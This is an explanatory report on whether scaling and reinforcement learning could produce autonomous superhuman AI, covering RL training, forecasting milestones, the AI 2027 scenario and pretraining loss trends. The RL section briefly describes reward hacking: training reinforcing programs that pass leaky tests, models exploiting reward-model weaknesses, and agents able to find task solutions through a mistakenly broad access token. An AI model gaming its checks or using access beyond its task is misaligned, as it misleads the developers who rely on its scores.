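# How plausible is the route from scaling and reinforcement learning to autonomous superhuman AI?

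## What do scaling, reinforcement learning and autonomous superhuman AI mean?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train one on a vast amount of text, train it further by trial and error on tasks (reinforcement learning), and then connect it to tools so that it can act on a computer. For several years they have improved these systems mainly by scaling, which means using larger networks, more data and more computing power in the same process. Many researchers expect this approach to lead to AI that works alone for long periods, handles unfamiliar situations and outperforms the best people at nearly every kind of mental work. Others think the approach lacks something essential.

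The expectation that scaling and reinforcement learning will lead to autonomous superhuman AI depends on several separate claims, any of which could be false. People also use the terms loosely, and can call a chess program "superhuman" or a car "autonomous".

### Pretraining

A neural network is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. In pretraining, a program cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and feeds them to the network. At each position, the network outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually comes next more probable. Nobody has to label the text by hand. A network can predict the next line of a physics derivation well only if it has stored a good deal of physics, so after trillions of these small adjustments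 it holds broad knowledge of the world as well as grammar and style.

Companies rarely publish the data and decisions behind their models. *K2-Horizon* (2026) is an exception, documenting how a team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence built six models from start to finish. The largest has about 375 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active for any given token. The team pretrained it on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific papers, including some synthetic text, which other models had written. The team then continued the same kind of training on a further 1.9 trillion tokens, chosen more carefully, which taught the model to handle much longer documents and included records of AI agents at work. Some current models are larger. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports 1.6 trillion parameters and 33 trillion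 tokens, and *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

A pretrained model is good at continuing text, but that does not always make it useful. When asked to fix a piece of code, it may write the fix, or it may continue the text as a forum thread, writing a next message in which somebody else asks for the same thing.

### One step of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains the predictor to complete tasks. The model makes an attempt, the attempt gets a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) recounts how OpenAI used human preferences as the score for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. People compared answers, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict which answer they would prefer.

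In a newer form of RL, called RLVR (reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards), the score comes from a grader or a set of software tests instead of the raters, as *Agent-RLVR* (2025) explains. RLVR is used on tasks with checkable results, which include mathematics problems with a known answer and most programming.

Suppose the model has to fix a function that counts the days between two dates but gets leap years wrong. It makes 16 attempts, which differ because it picks each token at random according to its own probabilities. A program then runs each version against a set of tests in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Say four attempts pass and score 1, while twelve fail and score 0.

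The training program next works out how much better or worse each attempt did than its group:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

Here the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. The program then shifts the weights so that the tokens the model wrote in passing attempts become more probable in their contexts and those it wrote in failing attempts become less probable, in proportion to the advantage. It skips text that came from the tools, since the model did not write it. Then the next batch of tasks begins.

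If only one attempt in 16 had passed, its advantage would have been about +3.87, so a rare success has a large effect on the weights. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the group. The *K2-Horizon* team, which used between 8 and 128 attempts per task, discarded such groups. For its reasoning training, it also removed problems that the model already solved more than 80% of the time. RL therefore needs a steady supply of tasks that the model solves only some of the time.

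The score also covers only the outcome, so it doesn't identify which steps of the reasoning were good. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) applied the same formula to a pretrained model without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, and training ran for 10,400 steps. Accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model's answers also grew much longer and began to include checks, reconsidered steps and alternative approaches, although the reward covered only the correctness of the answer and a simple format.

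The method is only as good as its tests. If the tests for the date function include no leap year, a function that ignores leap years gets full marks. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out that such gaps are worse than random scoring errors, because the same wrong program passes every time and training keeps reinforcing it. Solutions can also leak to the agents. The *K2-Horizon* engineers gave their agents a token for the code-hosting site GitHub that, by an oversight, also opened the team's private repositories, where agents could find the solutions to their tasks.

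Many valuable tasks, such as writing a wise business plan, can't be checked by running a program. For these tasks, developers now often use a language model as the judge. DeepSeek trains V4 to grade attempts against written criteria, and the *DeepSeek-V4* report calls the resulting scores highly robust. Yet in early 2025 DeepSeek had kept reward models out of its reasoning training, because it had found that a model under heavy RL learns to exploit the reward model's weaknesses. How well RL works without a reliable check is one of the main disputes about the route.

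### Thinking time, tools and memory

Once training ends, the developer freezes the weights. Running the finished model is called inference, and researchers call the computation it takes inference-time (or test-time) computation. A model uses more of it when it writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering. DeepSeek trained V4 to work at three levels of effort, from an immediate answer to exhaustive deliberation. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the smaller version of the model, with 284 billion parameters, performs comparably to the full-sized one on reasoning tasks when it can reason at greater length, but still trails it on factual knowledge and the more complex agent tasks.

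An agent is a model that uses tools in a loop. The surrounding software describes the available tools to the model, such as a search engine or a command line. The model writes a request in a fixed format, the software carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. This repeats until the model submits its work. *K2-Horizon* trained a model on office tasks such as producing documents and spreadsheets, and a typical run at the end of training took about 14 turns and 36,000 tokens. In runs of the paper's search agent, tools returned about 84% of the text.

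The agent's working memory is its context window, the amount of text the model can consider at one time. DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 both have windows of a million tokens, and V4 keeps its entire reasoning record during a long agent task. An agent can also write notes to files and look them up later. None of this changes the model's weights, so the agent retains what it has worked out only if the text is still in the window or has been stored. Continual learning, the lasting acquisition of new skills and concepts while a system is in use, would require more than this, though researchers disagree about how much more.

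### What "scaling" includes and "ordinary" excludes

A few years ago scaling meant a bigger network, more text and more computing power for pretraining. It now also means more RL tasks, more attempts at each and more thinking time per answer. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a survey written mostly at Google DeepMind, reports that over the past year the later training stages have begun to use as much computing power as pretraining, and even more. But pretraining still took most of the computation for K2-Horizon. Better algorithms count as well, since a method that reaches the same result with half the computation has the same effect as doubling the hardware. Effective compute accounts for both by multiplying computing power by gains in algorithmic efficiency.

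The claim at issue is that ordinary progress of this sort will be enough, without a new kind of AI. What counts as ordinary is partly a matter of judgement. Genewein and colleagues describe today's paradigm as pretraining a transformer (the network design Google researchers introduced in 2017), tuning it in several stages, freezing its weights, and adding thinking time and tools. They distinguish "evolutions" of this paradigm, such as much longer memory or continual learning, from "paradigm shifts", such as a completely new architecture or way of optimising the network. They also report a relatively broad consensus that today's paradigm, unchanged, will not reach even artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean roughly the level of a median person on most cognitive tasks. The serious version of the claim is therefore that today's paradigm plus evolutions will be enough.

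Some projects clearly fall outside it. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, describes one example, the plan of David Silver, who used to lead RL research at DeepMind, to build systems that learn from their own experience without imitating human data at all. DeepSeek-V4's redesigned attention mechanism, the part of the network that relates each token to earlier ones, falls inside, since the model remains a transformer and learns in the usual way. Continual learning could fall on either side. It is an ordinary improvement if longer context, good notes and periodic retraining turn out to be enough. If it takes a new rule by which a network can keep changing its weights safely during use, calling that an "evolution" stretches the word, and counting every future invention as an evolution would make the claim impossible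 to refute.

### Three properties that need not come together

Being superhuman at a task, working autonomously for a long time and adapting to new situations are different abilities. AlphaZero, a DeepMind system from 2017, taught itself chess by playing and beat Stockfish, the engine that grandmasters train against. It was superhuman at chess, but what it had learned would not help it fold a protein. Waymo's cars drive autonomously, with no person at the wheel. Their AI has driven more than 200 million miles on roads and billions more in simulation, but according to an article in Transformer, the cars still occasionally drive in circles for no apparent reason. By contrast, the article's author needed about 50 hours of supervised practice to pass a driving test in Florida. A new driver is far from superhuman, but has adapted to an unfamiliar task with very little experience.

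Current language models have these properties to uneven degrees. They are usually called "jagged" because the same system can be far above human level on one task and below it on a closely related one. This makes it easy to mistake evidence of one property for evidence of another. An AI that proves a hard theorem shows superhuman ability at that task, and perhaps an ability to work unsupervised for some hours or days. The proof is much weaker evidence of how well the system would do in its first month in an unfamiliar job.

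### The milestones

"AGI" has many meanings, so the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published the scenario *AI 2027*, defines narrower milestones. Three of them matter most here.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) milestone as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Because the humans in this comparison have no AI, a company could pass this point and still gain by keeping its staff. *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) sets a more exact test, requiring the AI to be able to do all of an AI project's coding and to have "research taste" as good as if every researcher on the project were as skilled as the best one. Research taste means skill at choosing directions and at picking and learning from experiments.

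A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as the top human experts at nearly every kind of mental work. The AI Futures Project counts a system as a TED-AI if, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, though not necessarily all at once.

Superintelligence is AI far beyond the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project requires it to exceed the best human by twice the margin that separates the best human from the median professional. If the best practitioner of a skill is three standard deviations above the median, a superintelligence must be nine above it. Genewein and colleagues instead require a system to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology. A system could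 meet the first standard but not the second, so forecasts of "superintelligence" are not always about the same thing.

A system that worked entirely in text and code, and invented and tested new training methods better than any human team, would be a SAR, because an AI company would choose it over the best researchers in the world. If it often misread medical scans and floor plans, it would not be a TED-AI, because hospitals and architecture firms would still need human experts. It would become a TED-AI if its makers fixed that weakness and every other, so that it equalled the best radiologist and the best architect. It would still not be a superintelligence, because it would only match the best experts in those fields.

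As of December 2026, AI has reached none of these milestones, although Lifland and colleagues expect a SAR in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. The AI results that Genewein and colleagues list include a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can grow without limit in finite time, and the translation of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, estimates that Anthropic is now making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI accounts for most of the acceleration.

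## What do the step-by-step accounts say will happen?

Several writers have set out, stage by stage, how today's training methods could lead to AI that outperforms people at nearly everything. Three of their accounts show how the argument has developed. The earliest dates from 2022, a few months before ChatGPT. The most detailed, from April 2025, gives a date for almost every step. The most recent is by a former doubter, who explained in November 2026 why he now expects such AI by 2030. All three rely on much the same steps, but in different orders.

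### One model trained on many tasks

Ajeya Cotra wrote *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* in July 2022, when she was a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. It describes the most straightforward way she could imagine to build "transformative AI", meaning AI that sets off an explosion of research in science and technology. She called the method human feedback on diverse tasks, and thought it needed very little innovation.

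In her example, a fictional company trains a single large neural network, first to predict and to imitate people, and then by reinforcement learning on a wide mixture of hard tasks, such as developing software, writing novels, playing games and forecasting events. The score combines people's ratings with automatic measures where they exist. The network could learn a separate trick for each task if there were only a few, but when the tasks are varied and hard enough, the best way to raise the score is to understand the world broadly and become good at making and carrying out plans. The company ends up with a capable autonomous planner and runs many copies of it as scientists and engineers, some of which work on better AI.

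Cotra's account depends mostly on the assumption that this method "scales far", meaning that larger networks and harder tasks are enough, without a change in the overall training strategy. She openly presented this as an assumption and did not try to prove it. There was little evidence either way in 2022, since nobody had yet trained a model on a broad range of long professional tasks. She also assumed that companies would push ahead without pausing. She estimated that transformative AI could plausibly arrive in 15 to 30 years, between 2037 and 2052.

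### A scenario with dates

In 2021, before joining OpenAI, Daniel Kokotajlo published a year-by-year forecast of AI. He correctly anticipated models that reason in writing, American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. The forecast stopped at 2026, and he later told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he had deleted the last chapter, in which AI was starting to automate its own development, because it was so confusing and uncertain.

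After leaving OpenAI, Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project to write a sequel to his earlier scenario. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which concentrates on models that can speed up AI research. The speedup is measured by a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much progress on algorithms in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it, including the time spent waiting for experiments to run.

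| Model | Date in the scenario | What is new | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Early 2026 | Codes very well, but is poor at long tasks and needs careful management | 1.5 |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | Never finishes training; runs experiments almost as well as the top experts, but has weaker research taste | 3 |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | Better than the best human coders, faster and cheap enough to copy widely | 4, rising to 10 by mid-2027 |
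| Agent-4 | September 2027 | Better than any human at AI research, and learns much more efficiently | 50 |

In AI 2027, superintelligence arrives in December 2027. By then OpenBrain has far more computing power, including new data centres that could train a model with about 500 times as much computation as GPT-4 used. But the scenario does not rely on scale alone, because the step from Agent-2 to Agent-3 depends on two advances that copies of Agent-2 help to make.

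One advance lets the model think without writing everything down. When a current model reasons at length, each token it writes carries forward only about 17 bits of information, while the network's internal state at that point consists of thousands of numbers. Agent-3 can pass that state back to itself and store it as memory. The other advance is a training loop. OpenBrain uses a lot of computation to get better answers than the model would normally give, by letting it think for longer or by running many copies and keeping the best attempts. It then trains the model to produce answers of that quality directly, and repeats the process. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned to play Go this way. The loop needs a way to recognise better answers, which is easy in Go or coding. AI 2027 assumes that by 2027 models will also be good enough at judging more subjective work.

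AI 2027 allows for bottlenecks. In the scenario, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. These copies only quadruple the pace of algorithmic progress, because coding has diminishing returns and experiments still need scarce computing power. Overall AI progress only doubles in pace, because the scenario attributes about half of past progress to growth in computing power, which Agent-3 does not speed up.

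Two calculations produce most of the dates. AI 2027 places the arrival of superhuman coding in March 2027 by extending METR's measurements of time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete at a given success rate. It starts at 30 minutes and assumes that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of slightly more than a year, at 80% success. About twelve doublings separate 30 minutes from a working year of 2,000 hours. At four months each, they would take four years. But AI 2027 expects each doubling to be 15% easier than the last, and if that means 15% quicker, all twelve would take about 23 months. The early date therefore depends heavily on the trend speeding up. The reasons given for expecting this include that AI would be doing part of the research and that, for people, a two-month task is not much harder than a one-month task.

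The other calculation covers the gap between a superhuman coder and a superhuman AI researcher. The authors guessed that human researchers alone would need 3.5 years to cross it, and that the multiplier would rise exponentially from 5 to 25 on the way:

time needed = time for humans alone × average of (1 ÷ multiplier)

The average is about 0.10, so 3.5 years shrinks to 0.35 years, or roughly four months. If the multiplier stayed at 5, the same work would take more than eight months. Nobody had direct evidence for any of these inputs, which were all described as highly uncertain.

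The *AI 2027* team considered 2027 the single most likely year for a superhuman coder, but its median dates ranged from 2028 to 2030. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the co-author Scott Alexander suggested reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning it moves faster than about four-fifths of the futures the team thought possible.

### How the scenario has fared

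AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) found that the quantities the group had predicted were moving at roughly 65% of the expected pace. At that rate, a change that takes a year in the scenario takes about 18 months in reality. The group judged most of its descriptive predictions to be on schedule. For example, AI agents appeared in mid-2025 and struggled to gain widespread use while coding agents took off, as predicted.

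The scenario's clearest early miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. It has the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual score reached only 74.5%. Respondents to a survey analysed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* also guessed too high, expecting 88% by the end of the year when the result was 81%. The scenario's time horizon forecast is harder to grade because the team's original graph contained an error. Progress ran at 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, but 1.04 times that of a corrected one.

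The forecasters had also overestimated how much AI was helping researchers. A randomised trial by METR, published after the scenario, found that the tools of early 2025 made open-source developers slower. In a reply to readers, the AI Futures Project (2026) said that AI was helping about as much in late 2025 as the team had previously thought it was at the start of that year. The scenario's business predictions were more accurate. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, though its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted.

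The forecasters were very unsure, but their best guess was that no company had done a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. If they are right, most of the year's progress came from something other than bigger single runs. They also noted that the leading American companies were within about two months of each other, whereas in the scenario OpenBrain leads by three to nine months.

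The evidence for 2026 is more favourable to the scenario. In the scenario, AI makes algorithmic research 1.9 times as fast by the end of the year, which would speed up AI progress as a whole by a factor of about 1.5. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed. That estimate covers one company and well-specified tasks, so it does not measure quite the same thing, but it suggests that research acceleration has caught up with the scenario and may be ahead of it. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is more sceptical, pointing out that Anthropic commissioned the assessment and redacted the evidence METR found most useful.

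Company valuations have lagged behind the scenario's. Its leading company is worth $2.5 trillion by 2026, while Anthropic sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion in its November share offering. The scenario's timelines model implied that by the end of 2026, AI would have an 80% success rate on tasks that take a skilled person about three working weeks. Longer time horizons like this are harder to check, because someone must first pay skilled people to do the tasks.

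The scenario's good record so far supports some parts of it much more than others. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered their account of 2025 and 2026 better grounded, since it mostly continues existing trends. From 2027 onwards, the scenario depends on how much AI speeds up its own development, and the predicted jump from a 4-fold to a 50-fold speedup within six months has not yet been tested. Kokotajlo still expected superintelligence in 2027 when he appeared in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

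Forecasts of this kind can also underestimate the pace of progress. Before her 2022 essay, Cotra built a model of AI timelines that assumed algorithms would become about 30% more efficient per year. Alexander puts the true rate at 200% in a retrospective quoted in a reader comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of an old image-recognition task, where researchers had already found most of the easy improvements.

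### A doubter changes his mind

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argued through 2025 that they were overlooking a basic weakness. In an essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site (2025), he described spending more than a hundred hours building small AI tools to help produce the show. He found it hard to get humanlike work out of the models because they do not improve on the job as a new employee would. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) turned this into an objection to reinforcement learning. Companies were paying suppliers to build practice environments that taught models to use a web browser or a spreadsheet. Patel argued that if a system that learned like a person were close, it would pick up such skills by itself and this whole approach would be doomed.

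Less than a year later he had moved to the other side. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. He calls this superintelligence, but it corresponds to the weaker milestone of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI. The argument runs as follows:

1. AI is already speeding up AI research. Patel cites METR's assessment and figures from the companies, including OpenAI's report that its heaviest AI users among researchers went from about $1,000 of coding agents a day to more than $7,000 over the summer of 2026.
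2. AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which AI has advanced so quickly, because researchers can measure whether a new method works without needing a deep theory of it.
3. AI will therefore match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months.
4. Automated researchers will then compress as much progress as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6, about six years' worth, into a single year. The resulting systems will be capable in the general way that people are.

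He reached this view over about three months, while debating the question with others and watching AI solve well-defined problems in mathematics. He still makes his earlier complaint. In Patel (2026), *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he agrees that current systems are worse than humans at almost everything, and says that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't be his video editor. But he no longer thinks AI has to overcome this weakness before it can automate AI research.

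The last step is the hardest to defend, because it moves from a narrow skill to general ability. Cindy Wu, one of the critics Patel answers, objects that most of the work of building general AI is defining good measures of it that a system cannot game. Patel replies that several already exist, including how well a model predicts text it has never seen and how fast it masters a new video game. He adds that improvements to learning methods tend to help with other tasks too. His example is the transformer, which researchers invented to improve machine translation and which turned out to be good at generating images. But the transformer is a famous success, and many ideas that helped on only one task have been forgotten, so we cannot judge from successes alone how often a measured gain carries over to other tasks.

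### The chain the accounts share

Each account needs a sequence of developments to happen, and most of them appear in all three. The table separates them into six links.

| Link | Cotra | Kokotajlo and colleagues | Patel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Inputs keep growing and pretraining keeps paying | Needed, as networks must get larger | Needed, though better algorithms drive most progress from mid-2027 | Pretraining must keep paying; AI researchers help to improve it |
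| 2. RL adds ability beyond imitation | Needed for every kind of task | Needed, at first for checkable tasks and later for fuzzy ones | Needed for checkable tasks |
| 3. Systems work alone for long periods | Needed for research in general | Needed for coding, then for AI research | Needed for AI research, but not yet for other jobs |
| 4. They learn lastingly from experience | Not a separate step | Begins before AI research is fully automated, and improves because of it | Not needed first; follows from automated research |
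| 5. They automate AI research and speed it up | One part of a wider automation of science | Central | Central |
| 6. The result is superhuman across all fields | Comes mainly from the variety of training tasks | Follows from automated research, in December 2027 | Follows from automated research, with the level of top experts by 2030 |

A chain like this can be unlikely to hold even when each link is likely. If all six links were necessary, and each had an 80% chance of holding given that the earlier ones did, the whole chain would have only about a 26% chance of holding. But not every account depends on all six links, and success at one can help with another.

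The accounts differ most clearly on how AI becomes broadly capable. For Cotra, a system becomes good at everything because its makers train it on a bit of everything. In the two later accounts, companies first build a system that excels at AI research, and that system finds the methods that make its successors good at everything else. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, likewise says that a company with a Superhuman AI Researcher can use it to build better AI, and so quickly reaches a Top-Expert-Dominating AI. This route can work even if today's systems remain poor at most jobs for now, but only if a rather narrow system can do AI research.

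### Must AI learn from experience before it can automate research?

The most important disagreement is about the order of links 4 and 5. In 2025 Patel treated the lack of lasting learning as an obstacle that would take years to remove. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever agreed with him, while Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei was more optimistic. In Patel's newer account, automated researchers arrive first and remove the obstacle.

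*AI 2027* falls in between. Agent-1 speeds up research by half without any special ability to learn on the job. OpenBrain then updates Agent-2's weights every day with new experience, and advances in memory and learning efficiency come later, largely from the AI researchers. But *AI 2027* also gives a reason this might not work. Even after Agent-3 takes over all the coding, people still contribute research taste, which is hard to train because research decisions take a long time to show results and there are few examples to learn from.

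Human researchers develop that taste over years of seeing which of their ideas fail. If there is no substitute for this, AI with frozen weights might write all the code and run all the experiments but still depend on people to choose the direction, and the acceleration would level off. But if notes and retraining are enough, AI's trouble in ordinary jobs is weak evidence that it won't take over AI research early. Patel could therefore largely accept a reader's objection that AI was doing nothing so impressive at the reader's workplace.

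Some researchers deny there is a separate obstacle. A commenter on Patel's June 2025 essay, on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, argued that the gap is quantitative, since AI is steadily learning more from each example. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, predicted that continued scaling would produce something indistinguishable from human learning "for free". He expects true continual learning to arrive eventually as a new type of AI, but thinks progress on the current path does not depend on it.

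The acceleration at Anthropic is evidence that AI can speed up research considerably before it learns the way people do. It doesn't show whether AI could take over the whole job without learning that way, because human researchers at the company still choose many of the research directions.

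## Can computing power keep growing, and does pretraining still pay?

Reinforcement learning starts from what a network has learned in pretraining, so every version of the route needs pretraining to keep producing better starting points. Developers must increase effective compute each year, and each increase must still produce a worthwhile improvement. In 2024 and 2025, many researchers believed that the improvements had stopped. Figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 largely support that belief for those two years, but also show rapid improvement since.

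### What a scaling law predicts

Researchers track pretraining by the loss, also called log-perplexity, which measures how badly a network predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the network assigns a probability to "chocolate" coming next. Researchers take the negative natural logarithm of that probability, do the same for every token in the test text, and average the results. The loss would be 0.69 if the network gave every correct token a 50% chance, and zero if it gave each one a 100% chance.

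In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues found that loss falls as a power of the computing power used, provided the network and the data grow as well. With an exponent close to the one they reported, the law is:

loss = constant × compute^(−0.05)

If a network starts with a loss of 1.00, ten times as much compute lowers the loss by 11%, to 0.89. Another tenfold increase, to a hundred times the original compute, lowers it by a further 11%, to 0.79. Halving the loss would take about a million times the original compute. Each equal percentage reduction requires multiplying compute by the same factor, so reducing the loss at a steady rate requires compute to grow exponentially.

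Real curves flatten sooner than this because part of any text is unpredictable. For example, no network can reliably predict which of several sensible names a programmer will give a variable. Researchers therefore add a constant to the formula for the loss that no network can get below. Genewein and colleagues write that scaling laws have predicted the effects of more compute well over a limited range, although the simple versions sometimes fail.

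### How fast effective compute grows

Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of effective compute by multiplying three trends from roughly the past decade.

| Source of growth | Factor per year |
|---|---|
| More computing power per dollar | 1.5 |
| More spending on hardware | 2.5 |
| More efficient algorithms | 3 |
| All three together | 11.25 |

They round the total, 11.25, down to 10. The first two factors multiply to 3.75, which is close to the fourfold yearly growth in the computing power of the largest training runs. Under the example law above, multiplying effective compute by 11.25 each year would lower the loss by about 11% a year.

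The figure for algorithms is the least certain of the three. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects several estimates that roughly agree. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, which means efficiency grows 2.8 times a year. Dario Amodei guessed about 4 times, and a study of prices arrived at about 3. But Genewein and colleagues also cite an estimate of 6 times a year, which would double total annual growth to more than 22 times.

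If companies spent the same amount on hardware every year, better hardware and algorithms would still multiply effective compute by 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 a year. At that rate, it would grow a thousandfold in a little over four and a half years, compared with three years at the full tenfold rate. Genewein and colleagues use a slightly lower figure, "at least 4×", for the yearly fall in the cost of running a fixed piece of AI work. At 4× a year, a job that needs $1 billion of computation today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

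That calculation is probably too generous, because it assumes algorithms would keep improving at the same pace on a flat budget. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and some improvements only show up in large ones. If algorithmic gains slowed to 1.5 times a year, the combined gain would be 2.25 times a year, and a thousandfold increase would take eight and a half years.

### The apparent stall

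Ilya Sutskever told the NeurIPS conference in December 2024 that pretraining as people knew it would end, because computing power was growing while there was only one internet to train on. OpenAI's releases in 2025 seemed to support his prediction. GPT-4.5 was a much larger network than its predecessors, but the company's next flagship, GPT-5, used less training compute than GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI, this was because companies put their limited computing power into post-training (RL and the other stages after pretraining), which still used only a small part of the total and produced large gains when scaled up. Epoch AI expected the pattern to reverse, with GPT-6 probably using more compute than GPT-4.5.

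Overall AI progress did not slow down in this period. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of ability and tested how well each predicted later results. On three of the measures, reasoning models, which developers train to think at length before answering, improved two to three times faster than other models. All three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where RL can use automatic checks. The fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks that allowed no outside tools and only five attempts, showed no acceleration, though Epoch AI had little early data for it.

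People outside the companies could therefore see that models were getting better, but not whether pretraining had contributed.

### OpenAI's loss record

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the loss of the company's pretrained models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), partly to propose loss as a basis for shared safety limits. OpenAI tested 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training data. According to *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76. These losses mean that the typical probability a model gave to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

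Most of the recent fall in loss came suddenly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss, although almost three years separate them. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, as expected for a larger network, so scaling was still working. From GPT-5.3 onwards the loss fell steeply, with a large drop between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 and another between GPT-6.2 and an internal model.

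*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 models. The loss falls by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. With so few models, the exact ratio depends on the method, and a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), gives METR's range as roughly four to ten times. Under a scaling law, if effective compute grows by the same factor each year, the loss should fall by slightly less each year, so even a fourfold speed-up is a sharp break.

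Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, where a network typically assigns the correct token a probability of about 50%. At the new pace, the loss would fall from 0.76 to that range in about five months.

### What could explain the break

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a fairly mundane explanation. OpenAI had tried and failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Its researchers kept finding improvements, and the company kept acquiring computing power, but neither reached a finished model. When OpenAI solved its training problems, two years of gains arrived almost at once. In support, gw cites a remark by OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, who described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition together.

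A rough calculation fits this account. Under the example law, cutting the loss from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 takes about 37 times as much effective compute, or about 1,000 times as much if 0.4 of the loss is an unavoidable floor. Growth of ten times a year would have supplied several thousand times as much between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and the autumn of 2026. On these assumptions, ordinary growth could account for the whole improvement, most of which came late. However, only OpenAI can know the right exponent and floor for its code, and a higher floor would steeply increase the compute required.

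Anthropic's figures also suggest that the faster fall in loss in 2026 was catching up. Techkoll reports that, in METR's view, Anthropic's loss fell faster that year too, but the speedup was less clear, partly because its loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. Anthropic therefore had less to catch up on. AI's help with the research may have contributed at both companies, but a loss curve can't show how much came from AI and how much from better hardware or human ideas.

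The break could also be partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz mentions that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this, and that OpenAI acknowledges its test sample is small. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but this is a poor explanation of the break, which came almost two years later. The newer system uses a larger vocabulary, so each token tends to cover more text and is harder to guess. Without a correction, this would make GPT-4o look worse than it is and hide some progress in 2024. A change in training data is a more serious possibility. The test consists entirely of code, so a company that trained on more code could lower this loss without making its models better at anything else.

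### What loss leaves out

Pachocki regards most other techniques as ways of using intelligence that comes from pretraining. If so, loss should track ability closely. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with figures that fit this badly. He agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not depend on RL, which comes later. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, lists the loss of several OpenAI models beside their scores on a general index of capability.

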